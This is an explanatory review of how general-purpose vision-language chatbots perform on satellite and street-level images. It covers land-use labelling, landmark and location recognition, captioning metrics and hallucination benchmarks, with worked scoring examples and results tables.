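# General-purpose multimodal chatbots for scene understanding and land-use classification: reliability and failure modes

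## What these chatbots are asked to do with images of places

A vision-language chatbot is a general-purpose AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. GPT-4V, which OpenAI released in 2023, was an early and much-tested example, and the current models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all accept images. People now show these chatbots overhead images of places, taken by satellite, aircraft or drone, and street-level images, which are ordinary photographs taken from the ground, usually from a road. They ask in plain language which stadium an image shows, what a scene contains, whether a block is housing or industry, or how many buildings stood in an area before a flood and how many are damaged now.

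Before chatbots, computers could answer some of these questions, but only through specialist models, which engineers train or fine-tune for one kind of image or task. *Good at captioning, bad at counting* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) gives the example of a United Nations analyst who wants to assess building damage after a disaster. The analyst must either mark the buildings by hand or know enough deep learning to find and run a damage-classification model, which may work badly in a region or year that its training data did not cover. A chatbot needs only the picture and the question. It works zero-shot, meaning without training on the task or worked examples in the prompt. This makes chatbots appealing, but their accuracy varies a great deal from task to task.

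### From picture to answer

Before an image reaches the model, the provider's software shrinks it if it exceeds a size limit, keeping its proportions. The software then cuts the image into small squares (patches), and a neural network called an encoder turns them into lists of numbers. A second component, the projector, converts these lists into the form the language model uses to represent words. The results are called image tokens, the counterpart of the words and word fragments in a text prompt. The language model uses these tokens and the question to generate its answer one text token at a time, each depending on everything before it. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models for Remote Sensing Image Understanding*, describe this chain of encoder, projector and language model as the typical design.

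A chatbot answers in free text, whereas a specialist classifier spreads its probability over a fixed list of classes. The chatbot may reply with a class that is not on the list, a paragraph, or a refusal, so scoring software has to extract a label from the reply. Ma and colleagues note that even a full stop after the answer can lower a model's measured accuracy if the software compares the text directly with the correct label.

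Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's models receive an image's metadata, so they get the coordinates, date and scale that often accompany a satellite image only if the user types them in. Both companies accept only common image formats such as JPEG and PNG, so a user with near-infrared or radar data must first convert it to an ordinary colour image. Zhang and Wang counted the lack of multispectral input among the basic limits of the models they tested.

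Shrinking an image does the most harm to small objects. At a ground sample distance of 0.5 m, meaning that each pixel covers a 0.5 m width of ground, a square scene 1 km wide is 2,000 pixels wide. A car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide is then 9 pixels long and has an area of about 32 pixels. For GPT-4V, OpenAI fitted the image within 2,048 by 2,048 pixels and then scaled its shortest side to 768 pixels, according to a user who quotes the company's documentation in *Resize parameter for gpt-4-vision-preview*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The first step leaves the scene unchanged, and the second shrinks it to 768 pixels wide. Each pixel now covers 1.3 m, so the car is about 3.5 pixels long and has an area of fewer than five pixels.

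Limits have risen since. The table applies several of them to the same scene, using the current developer guides from OpenAI and Anthropic's *Vision*.

| Model and setting | Limit that applies | Scene width after resizing | Ground per pixel | Length of the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V and GPT-4o, high detail | shortest side 768 pixels | 768 pixels | 1.30 m | 3.5 pixels |
| Claude, models before 4.7 | 1,568 patches of 28 × 28 pixels | about 1,090 pixels | 0.92 m | 4.9 pixels |
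| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | 2,500 patches of 32 × 32 pixels | 1,600 pixels | 0.63 m | 7.2 pixels |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 4,784 patches of 28 × 28 pixels | about 1,930 pixels | 0.52 m | 8.7 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 30,000 patches of 32 × 32 pixels | 2,000 pixels (no change) | 0.50 m | 9 pixels |

Google's *Media resolution* gives the image limits for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 in tokens and lists no pixel sizes, so the same calculation is not possible. The default is about 1,120 tokens per image, and other settings range from 280 to 2,240. All these figures apply to the interfaces that programmers use, and a consumer app may shrink a picture further.

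A user can avoid the loss by cutting the scene up first. GPT-4V's rule would have left nine crops of about 667 pixels a side unchanged. However, a crop may lose context, showing half a school and none of the streets around it. Enlarging a coarse image adds no detail. Images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have a ground sample distance of 10 m, so the same 1 km scene is only 100 pixels wide and a car is less than half a pixel long.

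Higher image resolution does not solve every problem. OpenAI still warns that its models may give approximate counts and struggle with precise location, rotated images, and panoramic or fisheye images, which are common in street-level photography. Anthropic says its models' coordinates and counts are approximate, especially for large numbers of small objects, and warns of errors on images under 200 pixels.

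### Land cover and land use

Land cover is what physically covers the ground, such as trees, water, grass or concrete. Land use is what people use the ground for, such as housing, schooling or industry. The two often go together, and many datasets mix them in one list of classes, but identifying them from a picture poses different problems.

Land cover, such as water or forest, is directly visible in colour and texture if the image is sharp enough. Land use has to be inferred. This can be easy when the use has shaped the ground, as with a golf course or a stadium, but it is often hard. A mown lawn may belong to a park, a school or a cemetery. A long flat roof may cover a warehouse, a supermarket or a factory, and a building with shops on the ground floor and flats above has two uses. Telling these uses apart may require a sign over the door, an entry in a register, or knowledge of what happens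 inside.

GPT-4V's errors fit this account. On satellite images from the fMoW dataset, it often labelled schools, places of worship, offices and car parks as multi-unit housing. Zhang and Wang point out that such places commonly stand among homes, so one image contains both. The right label then depends on which part of the image the question is about, so some of the error comes from the question, and a better model might not avoid it.

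### How testers score the answers

Testers score a model by comparing its answers with reference labels, the answers they treat as correct. These labels usually come from a person or an official map. The most informative record of the comparison is a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each true class received each predicted label. Here is an invented example for 100 overhead images.

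| True class | Labelled housing | Labelled school | Labelled church | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 54 | 5 | 1 | 60 |
| School | 13 | 11 | 1 | 25 |
| Church | 9 | 4 | 2 | 15 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, which here is 54 + 11 + 2 out of 100, or 67%. It can overstate a model's ability, because answering "housing" every time without looking would score 60% on these images.

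Precision and recall take one class at a time. Precision is the share of the given labels that are right. The model said "school" 20 times and was right 11 times, so its precision for schools is 0.55. Recall is the share of the true cases that the model found: 11 of 25 schools, or 0.44. A planner who wants a list of schools without false entries cares about precision, and one who must not miss a school cares about recall. The F1 score combines the two in their harmonic mean:

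F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model needs both to be high to get a high F1. In the example, F1 is 0.79 for housing, 0.49 for schools and 0.21 for churches. The plain average is 0.50, well below the accuracy, because it gives the rare classes the same weight as the common one. Some testers instead weight each class by its size, which here gives 0.63. An "average F1" can refer to either, so readers should check which one is reported.

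The chance level is the score expected from blind guessing. It is 20% on a question with five options and one right answer, and much lower on tests with many classes. Zhang and Wang put it at about 3% for both of their single-label land-use tests. An accuracy of 19% would be no better than guessing on a five-option question, but on a test with about sixty classes it means that the model extracts some information from the image, though far too little to make a map.

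Counting and locating need other measures. For counts, the mean absolute error is the average gap between the model's count and the true one, while R² measures how closely the model's counts rise and fall with the true ones across images. A model that always outputs half the true number of cars has a large error but a good R², and a user could correct its counts by doubling them. To locate an object, the model returns the corners of a box. The score is intersection over union, which is the area shared by the model's box and the reference box divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match, and testers commonly count a box as correct above 0.5.

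### Zhang and Wang's benchmark

Zhang and Wang, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, released their benchmark in January 2024 and published it that June at a workshop of the computer-vision conference CVPR. It remains a useful frame because it tested the same models on nearly the full range of tasks people ask of them with overhead images. The tasks fall into three groups: understanding the scene, locating and counting objects, and detecting change between two dates. Zhang and Wang assembled the questions for the landmark test themselves, and the other tests reuse public datasets.

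| Group | Task | Source of the images | Ground sample distance | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene understanding | Pick a landmark's name from five | US government aerial photographs | – | 602 |
| | Write a caption | RSICD, from online map services | – | 8,730 training and 1,009 validation |
| | Label land use | fMoW-WILDS, worldwide satellite images | about 0.5 m | 2,000 |
| | Label land use | PatternNet, Google satellite maps | 0.23 to 1.17 m | 1,000 |
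| | Tick all land-cover types present | BigEarthNet, Sentinel-2 images | 10 m | 1,000 |
| Locating and counting | Draw a box around a described object | DIOR-RSVG, satellite images | – | drawn from 23,463 |
| | Count trees | NEON, US forests from the air | 0.1 m | 194 |
| | Count vehicles | COWC, four locations from above | 0.15 m | 1,000 |
| | Count animals | Tilted helicopter photographs, Kenya | – | 112 |
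| | Count buildings | xBD, satellite images of disaster areas | under 0.8 m | 933 |
| Change detection | Count buildings by level of damage | xBD, before-and-after pairs | under 0.8 m | same set |

Five models were tested on these tasks. Four were open models that anyone could download: LLaVA-v1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat, and two versions of InstructBLIP, one built on the language model FLAN-T5-xxl and the other on Vicuna-13b. The fifth, GPT-4V, was closed. No prompt contained a worked example, so every result is zero-shot. For captioning, land use on fMoW-WILDS, drawing boxes and counting vehicles, the paper also quotes a specialist model's score on the same dataset, which gives a sense of how well a model can do on those images. GPT-4V did well on landmarks, captions and some land-use labels, but badly on locating objects, most counting and assessing damage.

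Some design choices affect how to read the scores. The PatternNet classes were rearranged so that no two overlapped. The fMoW classes were left unchanged because other researchers already used them for comparison, and they include "airport", "airport hangar" and "airport terminal" as separate options. A model that answers "airport" for a picture of a terminal is therefore marked wrong, even though the answer is reasonable. The landmarks are all in the United States and cluster on the coasts. The failures were not sorted systematically by cause, so it is often unclear whether a wrong answer came from poor perception, missing knowledge or bad reasoning.

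### The models since GPT-4V

OpenAI's current guide to image input no longer lists GPT-4V. OpenAI has since released GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, several numbered successors up to GPT-5.6, and GPT-6 Astra. The leading models of late 2026 are the GPT-6 Astra line, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4. GPT-4V scores are evidence about the technology of 2023 and 2024, and are now mainly useful for showing which tasks were hard and why.

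Published tests on images of places lag well behind the release of new models. Ma and colleagues surveyed the field up to July 2026 and compared general chatbots with specialist remote-sensing models. GPT-4o is the only commercial model in their comparison for scene classification and most question answering. They report results for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on locating objects. The newest commercial model they cover, GPT-5.2, appears only in the results for XLRS-Bench, a test built on very large overhead images. OpenAI has already scheduled GPT-5 for shutdown, and Anthropic's current guide does not list Claude Sonnet 4.

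On XLRS-Bench, GPT-5.2 averaged 47.5% and GPT-4o 38.1%. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 19.6% to 43.0% at naming object categories, but only from 16.8% to 17.0% at classifying the land use of a whole scene. Ma and colleagues took these figures from other papers, so differences in set-up may account for part of the gap between the models. Still, the results suggest that two or three years of progress have reduced some of GPT-4V's weaknesses but not all of them.

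The survey has no results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, though separate studies of them may exist. *RRS-10K* (2026), another benchmark from July 2026, collects rare kinds of remote-sensing image and cites GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which suggests that testing is moving to later models. Newer scores on the older public datasets also need some caution, because a recent model's training data may include the test images.

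## Recognising landmarks and locations

A chatbot can identify the place in a picture in several ways. *From Pixels to Places* (2025), a benchmark for locating photographs, separates explicit indicators, such as landmarks and signs, from contextual cues, such as architectural style, vegetation and spatial layout. Legible text is the easiest indicator to use, because the model only has to read it. A distinctive shape can also be enough on its own to identify the place. Without either, the model has to combine weaker evidence, such as a building style, a kind of tree or a road marking, which often identifies only the region. If the question offers a list of names, the model can also rule out those that do not fit and choose among the rest without recognising the place.

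GPT-4V used different kinds of evidence to answer two of Zhang and Wang's questions. One question offered five stadiums, and the aerial image showed the word "BROWN" on the field. GPT-4V read the word and chose Brown Stadium. Another image showed a city hall with no readable text. GPT-4V noted an angular building with a large open space in the centre, identified the style as Brutalist, and chose Boston City Hall. It added that the other listed buildings were less likely subjects for an aerial photograph because they were relatively obscure, a reason that does not depend on the image.

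Newer models still depend on finding the identifying detail. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim et al., 2026) studied four models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When these models got factual questions about pictured subjects wrong, they had misidentified the subject in 76% of cases, and giving them its name fixed 85% of those errors. One example image is an aerial view of a campus with brick buildings, lawns and a white domed stadium. A model that reasons only from this general description concludes that the campus is the University of Northern Iowa, but identifying the stadium as the Carrier Dome leads it to the correct answer, Syracuse University.

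To measure the effect, Min and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts. They stopped a failed chain of reasoning just before its first wrong name, inserted some text and let the model continue. Compared with inserting nothing, inserting a distinctive detail raised the share of correct names by 13.3 percentage points, while inserting more general description raised it by 2.1 points. The details were strong hints, since the researchers kept only those from which a language model could name the subject without seeing the picture. Even so, the result suggests that asking a chatbot for a longer description before it names a place will help little.

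### GPT-4V on 602 landmarks seen from above

For their landmark test, Zhang and Wang matched entries in the Google Landmarks dataset with outlines in OpenStreetMap, kept the 602 in the United States, and obtained an aerial image of each. Each question listed the correct name and four wrong ones drawn at random from the same Wikidata category, so the wrong options for a stadium were other stadiums. They prompted for an educated guess with step-by-step reasoning.

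GPT-4V chose the right name 67.1% of the time, and the four open models did so between 29% and 40% of the time. Random guessing among the five names would be right 20% of the time. If a model recognises a share *k* of the landmarks and guesses at random for the rest, its accuracy *a* is *k* + 0.2 × (1 − *k*), so *k* = (*a* − 0.2) ÷ 0.8. The last column of the table uses this formula to correct GPT-4V's scores for guessing.

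| Category | Landmarks | Median area (km²) | Accuracy | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural parks and reserves | 294 | 16.92 | 0.735 | 0.67 |
| Historical and cultural sites | 82 | 1.65 | 0.720 | 0.65 |
| Infrastructure and urban features | 26 | 0.35 | 0.731 | 0.66 |
| Government and public buildings | 58 | 0.15 | 0.655 | 0.57 |
| Sports and entertainment venues | 90 | 0.024 | 0.644 | 0.56 |
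| Places of worship | 47 | 0.002 | 0.213 | 0.02 |
| Miscellaneous | 5 | 221.61 | 0.800 | 0.75 |
| All | 602 | 2.49 | 0.671 | 0.59 |

Parks make up almost half of the test and raise the overall score. Without them, GPT-4V's accuracy is about 0.61, or 0.51 after the correction. It did no better than guessing on places of worship, getting 10 out of 47 right.

Zhang and Wang suggest that the churches were too small, so the images showed none of the surroundings that might have helped. Size is probably only part of the explanation, because GPT-4V scored nearly as well on sports venues as on parks, though the typical venue covers about a seven-hundredth of the area of the typical park. Stadiums differ in shape when seen from above and may have a name painted on the field, whereas many church roofs look alike. However, the open model LLaVA-v1.5 scored 0.383 on places of worship, its second-best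 category, so the images or the lists of names may have held some usable information.

The correction for chance assumes that the names contain no clues to the answer, which is doubtful. The right name always came from a collection of photographed landmarks, while the wrong ones were random Wikidata entries, so picking the most famous name would often work. GPT-4V's remark about obscure buildings shows that it took fame into account. Running the test with the names but no images would show how much this matters. Elimination also raises scores, because a model that rules out three of the four wrong names and guesses between the remaining two will be right half the time. The 0.59 is therefore better read as a rough upper limit on the share of landmarks GPT-4V recognised, though counting refusals as errors lowered its score slightly. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 0.71.

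### Right answers with poor reasons

Identifying a landmark by elimination fails when the model misreads the image. Given an image of the Nebraska State Capitol, GPT-4V correctly stated that the Nebraska capitol has a unique tower-like structure. But it found no tower in the image, so it ruled out Nebraska and chose the California State Capitol. The camera's slanted view may have made the tower hard to identify.

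By contrast, GPT-4V correctly named Johnson Hall State Historic Site, but the only visual details in its reasoning were grass, trees, a prominent building and modern roads nearby. The reasoning also included a claim that the five sites were probably in different environments, but it did not describe those environments or identify which one matched. Some of the other sites are in dry parts of the West, so GPT-4V may have used the greenery to rule them out. It may also have made a lucky guess, and the written reasoning does not show which.

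Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *GeoRC*, measured the quality of the reasons chatbots give for their location guesses, using 500 scenes from GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where a street-level image was taken. Three champion-level players wrote 800 explanations of how they would locate the scenes, and a language model compared the chatbots' reasons with theirs point by point. Gemini 3 Pro named the right country for 90.4% of the scenes, but its reasons reached an F1 score of only 40, while the experts' explanations scored about 57 against one another. GPT-4.1's reasons scored highest of any model, at 44, though it named the right country for only 77.8% of the scenes. A language model that was given the location but not the image scored 18 by inventing plausible clues, and some small open models scored only a few points more.

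Most of the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and the experts comes from clues the model left out. Its precision was 52, close to the experts' 55, but its recall was 38 against their 65. Some of the missing clues are specific to the game, such as the appearance of the Street View car, and matter little to other users. Talreja and colleagues also found that models tended to choose a location first and then justify it, sometimes inventing details that were not in the image.

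In *Where on Earth?*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) similarly found that models' use of visual clues verified by human annotators correlated only weakly with the quality of their final answers (0.12 to 0.39, depending on the model). GPT-5 had the lowest correlation, partly because it shows users only a summary of its reasoning. Users can check a listed clue against the picture, but a convincing list of clues is weak evidence that the location is right.

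### Naming a place without a list

A model answering an open question has no answer options to eliminate. *WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, contains 3,500 open questions about pictured things, including about 510 locations and buildings. It excludes images with text that would give the answer away and counts correct but vague answers as wrong. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 47.4% correct, followed by Moonshot's own Kimi K2.5 with 46.3%.

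Kimi K2.5 had the highest F-score on locations and buildings (46.8), followed by Gemini 3 Pro (44.7), Claude Opus 4.5 (36.5), GPT-5.2 (29.1) and GPT-4o (20.6). The F-score here combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

The scores are low partly because the researchers filtered out easy questions. They first ran five models on the questions, dropped every question that all five answered correctly, and removed many of the other easy ones. All five models failed on 28% of the questions that remained. Accuracy on world-famous landmarks should therefore be much higher than 47%. Difficulty rose with rarity, estimated from how often a name occurs in a large vocabulary drawn from the web, so answers about local monuments are much more likely to be wrong.

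The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were correct. WorldVQA asked models for a confidence score with each answer, and Gemini 3 Pro gave at least 95% for more than 85% of the questions. It answered only about 47% of the whole test correctly, so at most about 56% of those near-certain answers can have been right. Even for Kimi K2.5, the best calibrated model, stated confidence differed from accuracy by 38 percentage points on average.

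Open questions do not always produce lower scores than multiple-choice ones, although GPT-4V's 67% and Gemini 3 Pro's 47% might suggest that they do. Qian and colleagues asked models to identify the country in 500 street-level panoramas, with four options for each. They removed easy images, such as those with national flags, and took the wrong options mainly from neighbouring countries. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 68.4%, or 0.58 after correcting for the 25% chance level. The same model named the right country in 91.2% of Talreja and colleagues' scenes without being given options. The choice of images and the plausibility of the wrong options can affect accuracy more than whether options are given.

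### Placing photographs on the map

Most place-recognition tests of models from 2025 and 2026 use ground-level photographs. They show progress in matching pictures to places, but do not measure how a current model would score on the 602 aerial landmarks.

Models identify countries much more reliably than cities. In *GeoAgent* (2026), accuracy across models ranged from 52% to 81% for countries and from 14% to 50% for cities. Gemini 3 Flash had a median error of 5 km, compared with 996 km for the human reference.

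Expert players are much harder to beat. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models in a stored copy of Street View where they could turn, zoom and walk. One task used 42 rounds from the finals of the GeoGuessr world championship. An answer *d* kilometres from the true location earns 5,000 × exp(−10*d* ÷ 14,917) points, so an error of 100 km loses about 320 points and one of 1,000 km loses about half the total. Another task asked models to name the street, city, state or country in 80 places, with no answer options to choose from. The table shows selected results, with each average score also converted into the distance that would earn it.

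| Player | Championship rounds (points) | Equivalent distance | Places named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4,770 | 70 km | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4,352 | 207 km | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3,923 | 362 km | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,815 | 404 km | 62.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,821 | 854 km | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 594 | 3,179 km | 47.5% |

The human score uses the better of two finalists' guesses in each round, which favours the humans. The finalists had one minute and a map, while the models had up to 40 steps and no map. Across all the models, 46% of attempts at the championship rounds scored zero, mostly because the model declined to answer or ran out of steps before answering, so the lowest scores are a poor measure of geographic knowledge. On a separate set of 80 locations, GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points overall but 4,324 on the locations it answered. Those locations may have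 been easier, but a chatbot that often declines can still be accurate when it answers. The 23 models do not include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

A famous shape can also lead a model to the wrong place, as the Eiffel Tower replica in Las Vegas might. *HoloGeo* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,000 such pictures. The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to different locations with the landmark visible and with it masked, and kept the pictures in which the landmark shifted the model's prediction away from the true location. GPT-4o's answer was within 25 km of the true location for 30.5% of these pictures and within 750 km for 67.8%. Because the researchers chose pictures that mislead a model, these figures do not measure how often the problem arises in ordinary use.

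Finding one known landmark is a narrower task that suits a specialist model. However, when *From Street View to Visual Network* (Fan, Fujiwara and colleagues, 2025) searched street images for six famous structures, only 68% of the reported sightings were correct.

Users often add a hint about where they think a picture was taken, and some models repeat it. *GeoContext* (2026) gave models such hints. Claude Opus 5 located 52.6% of pictures to within 1 km and repeated the hint in 19.2% of trials. The smaller open model Qwen3-VL-8B located 30.6% or 32.6%, close to the much larger Qwen3-VL model, but repeated the hint in 42.3% of trials. Users who want an independent check can ask where the picture was taken before suggesting a place.

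### Differences between regions

Zhang and Wang report that GPT-4V generally did better on landmarks in coastal states, with over 70% correct in most West Coast and Northeast states. That threshold is only slightly above its national average of 67%, and the model also had perfect scores in the inland states of Iowa, Arkansas and South Dakota.

Small samples could explain both findings. The test averages 12 landmarks per state, but they cluster on the coasts, so many inland states have only a few. A model with a true accuracy of 67% everywhere would get all the landmarks right in 30% of states with three landmarks. In a state with ten, its score could easily fall between 40% and 90%. The mix of parks, stadiums and churches may also differ between states. For now, the coastal advantage is therefore only a possibility. A fairer test would pool the inland states and compare landmarks of the same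 kind.

The evidence for differences between countries is stronger. Qian and colleagues took 310 images from videos in which people work out where a picture was taken. The YouTube images mostly show Europe and America, and the images from the Chinese site Bilibili mostly show China. The study scored text answers by the share of levels, from country down to street, that a model got right before its first mistake. Without web search, the models averaged 61% on the YouTube images and 18% on the Bilibili images. The paper calls the YouTube score "42.7% higher", but the difference is 42.7 percentage points, and the YouTube score is more than three times the Bilibili score.

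Part of the gap may come from the test itself, since the two sites may feature puzzles of different difficulty and a model gets no credit for naming the country when a hint has already given it. Scores based on distance avoid the second problem and still show a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 1 km on 58% of the YouTube images and 2% of the Bilibili ones. It came within 200 km on 86% and 53%, so for the Bilibili images it often found roughly the right part of China but rarely the exact spot.

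Other tests may hide such differences because of where their images come from. *Pinpoint* (2026) notes that three widely used photo collections come from Flickr, an American site, and lean towards densely populated, English-speaking regions. Two of them date from 2017, so current models have probably seen some of their pictures in training. Street View has broader coverage, but little or no imagery of mainland China and much of Russia and Africa, so tests built on it reveal little about how well chatbots recognise places there.

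## Describing a scene in words

A caption is a free-text description of an image, from a short sentence to several paragraphs long. A chatbot writes it token by token, like any other answer, and the request largely determines its length and content. For example, in *VHM*, Pang, Weng and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemini to start with the image's type, resolution and overall scene, then give the number, colour, material, shape, size and position of the objects, leaving out anything it could not determine confidently.

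Captions are harder to score than landmark names because two people can correctly describe the same harbour in almost entirely different words. A caption can also get the scene right but describe a ship incorrectly and leave out a bridge. Testers compare captions with human-written ones, use another model to measure how well the text matches the image, or ask people or chatbots to judge.

### Scoring by shared words

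BLEU, a measure borrowed from machine translation, starts from the share of a caption's words that also occur in a reference caption. A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in the reference. BLEU-1 uses single words, and BLEU-2 to BLEU-4 add runs of two to four words. If *p*ₙ is the share of matching runs of *n* words, then

BLEU-N = B × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/N), with the product running up to n = N

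B is 1 if the caption is at least as long as the reference. If the caption is shorter, B is exp(1 − *r* ÷ *c*), where *c* is the number of words in the caption and *r* is the number in the reference. This stops a model from scoring well by writing only two or three words that are likely to match.

One human caption in RSICD, the dataset that Zhang and Wang used, reads "many white planes are parked at the airport". The table shows how three invented captions score against it. Suppose the planes are parked and the image also shows parking areas and a control tower.

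| Caption | True? | Words that match | BLEU-1 | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| many planes are parked at the airport | yes | 7 of 7 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| many white planes are flying over the airport | no | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| white airplanes stand on the tarmac of an airport near parking areas and a control tower | yes | 3 of 16 | 0.19 | 0 |

The last caption is correct and the most informative, but only "white", "the" and "airport" match. "Airplanes" doesn't count as a match because the annotator wrote "planes", and each additional true detail lowers the share of matching words. The false caption scores four times as high. RSICD has three to five captions per image, which gives a synonym more chances to match, but a detail that no annotator mentioned still lowers the score.

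Other word-based measures fix parts of this problem. METEOR accepts synonyms and different forms of a word, and ROUGE measures how much of the reference the caption covers. CIDEr gives extra weight to phrases that several annotators of the same image used. SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations in the captions. However, *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025) points out that none of these measures uses the image, and that they often agree only weakly with human judgement.

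### Scoring against the image

CLIPScore compares the caption with the image itself, using CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers and has learned to give matching pairs similar lists. The score is 2.5 times the cosine similarity between the caption's and image's lists, or zero if the similarity is negative. RefCLIPScore is the harmonic mean of the CLIPScore and the caption's highest similarity to any reference caption, so it still depends partly on what the annotators wrote.

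CLIP can process at most 77 tokens of text, so it is poorly suited to long captions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *Evaluating Remote Sensing Image Captions Beyond Metric Biases* that a single similarity score for the whole image can hide small errors and missing details. For example, a caption that puts a lake on the wrong side of a town may get nearly the same CLIPScore as a correct one, because the two captions share almost all their words.

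### GPT-4V on the RSICD captions

Zhang and Wang gave the models the same five rules that RSICD's student annotators had received. The rules required at least six words and prohibited compass directions, as well as vague words such as "many" where there is nothing to compare with. The caption about the white planes seems to break the rule on vague words, so a model that followed the rule would match that caption less closely.

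| Model | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | CLIPScore | RefCLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model trained on RSICD | 0.500 | 0.178 | – | – |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 0.355 | 0.050 | 0.739 | 0.773 |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna) | 0.317 | 0.042 | 0.821 | 0.787 |
| InstructBLIP (FLAN-T5) | 0.292 | 0.030 | 0.783 | 0.776 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.275 | 0.029 | 0.797 | 0.765 |
| GPT-4V | 0.257 | 0.023 | 0.777 | 0.754 |

GPT-4V came last on both BLEU-1 and RefCLIPScore. The older model, a small network trained on RSICD's own captions, had learned the annotators' phrasing and scored almost twice as high on BLEU-1. On RefCLIPScore, which Zhang and Wang recommend as the main measure, the best and worst chatbots differ by only 0.033. GPT-4V scored higher than LLaVA-v1.5 on CLIPScore but lower on RefCLIPScore, so including the human captions reversed their order.

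Zhang and Wang argue that GPT-4V's captions were more detailed than those of the other models and the human annotators. For the airport image, GPT-4V and Qwen-VL-Chat mentioned the tarmac, parking areas and a control tower, while the Vicuna version of InstructBLIP described some of the planes as airborne. For an image of dense housing, GPT-4V correctly mentioned water nearby, but LLaVA-v1.5 and the Vicuna version of InstructBLIP wrongly placed the water in the middle of the picture.

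This case is based on two images that the researchers picked by hand. They did not count errors over a random sample, so the examples show that GPT-4V could write a better caption, but not how often it did. The examples are also hard to reconcile with the recommended measure, because the Vicuna version of InstructBLIP made a mistake on both images but has the highest CLIPScore and RefCLIPScore in the table. Either the measures don't detect such mistakes or the two images are unusual.

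Chen and colleagues have since tested the measures themselves on a larger scale. For each test image in another dataset, UCM, they drew three captions from a pool of six models, some general and some trained for overhead images. Graduate researchers in remote sensing then ranked the captions for accuracy and completeness, detail, and spatial relations, without knowing which model had written them. The table shows how closely each measure agreed with their ranking, on a scale from 100 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −100 (the reverse order).

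| Measure | Agreement with the experts (Kendall's τ_b × 100) |
|---|---|
| CIDEr | −43.6 |
| BLEU-1 | −32.2 |
| METEOR | −21.7 |
| SPICE | −12.4 |
| CLIPScore | 25.8 |
| ReconScore | 28.8 |

All the word-based measures tended to give higher scores to the captions that the experts liked less, partly because the experts' criteria favoured full descriptions, which word overlap penalises. ReconScore, the researchers' own measure, uses an image generator to draw a scene from the caption and a second model to compare the drawing with the original image. It did only slightly better than CLIPScore, and neither agrees with the experts closely enough to determine which of two particular captions is better.

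These results support Zhang and Wang's distrust of BLEU, but they do not show that GPT-4V wrote the best captions on RSICD. There is little evidence on newer chatbots, and Ma and colleagues left captioning out of the tests they ran for their 2026 survey.

### Statements the image does not support

A hallucination is a statement about an image that the image does not support. A caption may mention a ship that is not there, give a grey roof the wrong colour, or put a car park on the wrong side of a stadium. *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026) attributes the problem in overhead images to small objects, unclear boundaries between land covers, and dense layouts. Training text is another source of hallucinations, because language models wrote much of it and it does not always match the images.

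An early mistake can also lead to later ones, because the model continues from its own words, so a long, consistent description can rest on one error. *RSHallu* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the specialist model VHM was asked about a bridge that does not exist. Its answer began with "Yes" and went on to give the number and location of bridges.

RSHallu, released in February 2026, is a test of 2,023 questions with reference answers. Its images come from four public datasets. Three experts wrote 1,080 of the question-answer pairs and included misleading ones, such as asking where a ship is in an image without ships. The test distinguishes five kinds of error:

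- **image attributes**, such as taking a greyscale image for a colour one or misjudging the resolution;
- **the scene**, such as calling a railway station an industrial complex;
- **the existence of objects**;
- **the attributes of objects**, such as colour, shape and position;
- **relations between objects**, such as which is larger or which lies to the left.

Experts scored 300 answers from each model, giving 1 for no hallucination, 0 for an obvious one and 0.5 when they could not tell. The average score, shown below as a percentage, is the hallucination-free rate. All seven models are small and open, and the last four specialise in overhead images.

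| Model | Image attributes | Scene | Existence | Object attributes | Relations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 17 | 82 | 87 | 52 | 75 | 69 |
| Qwen2-VL | 61 | 79 | 74 | 57 | 68 | 68 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 38 | 85 | 56 | 49 | 54 | 53 |
| VHM | 91 | 81 | 75 | 49 | 80 | 68 |
| LHRS-Bot-Nova | 73 | 87 | 79 | 49 | 54 | 67 |
| GeoChat | 75 | 55 | 42 | 38 | 48 | 44 |
| LHRS-Bot | 17 | 42 | 43 | 29 | 42 | 36 |

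Most models identified the general scene far more reliably than the attributes of objects in it, and none exceeded 57% on attributes. Specialist training did not guarantee fewer hallucinations. With 300 answers per model, an overall rate near 68% is uncertain by about five points either way, so the top four models are effectively tied.

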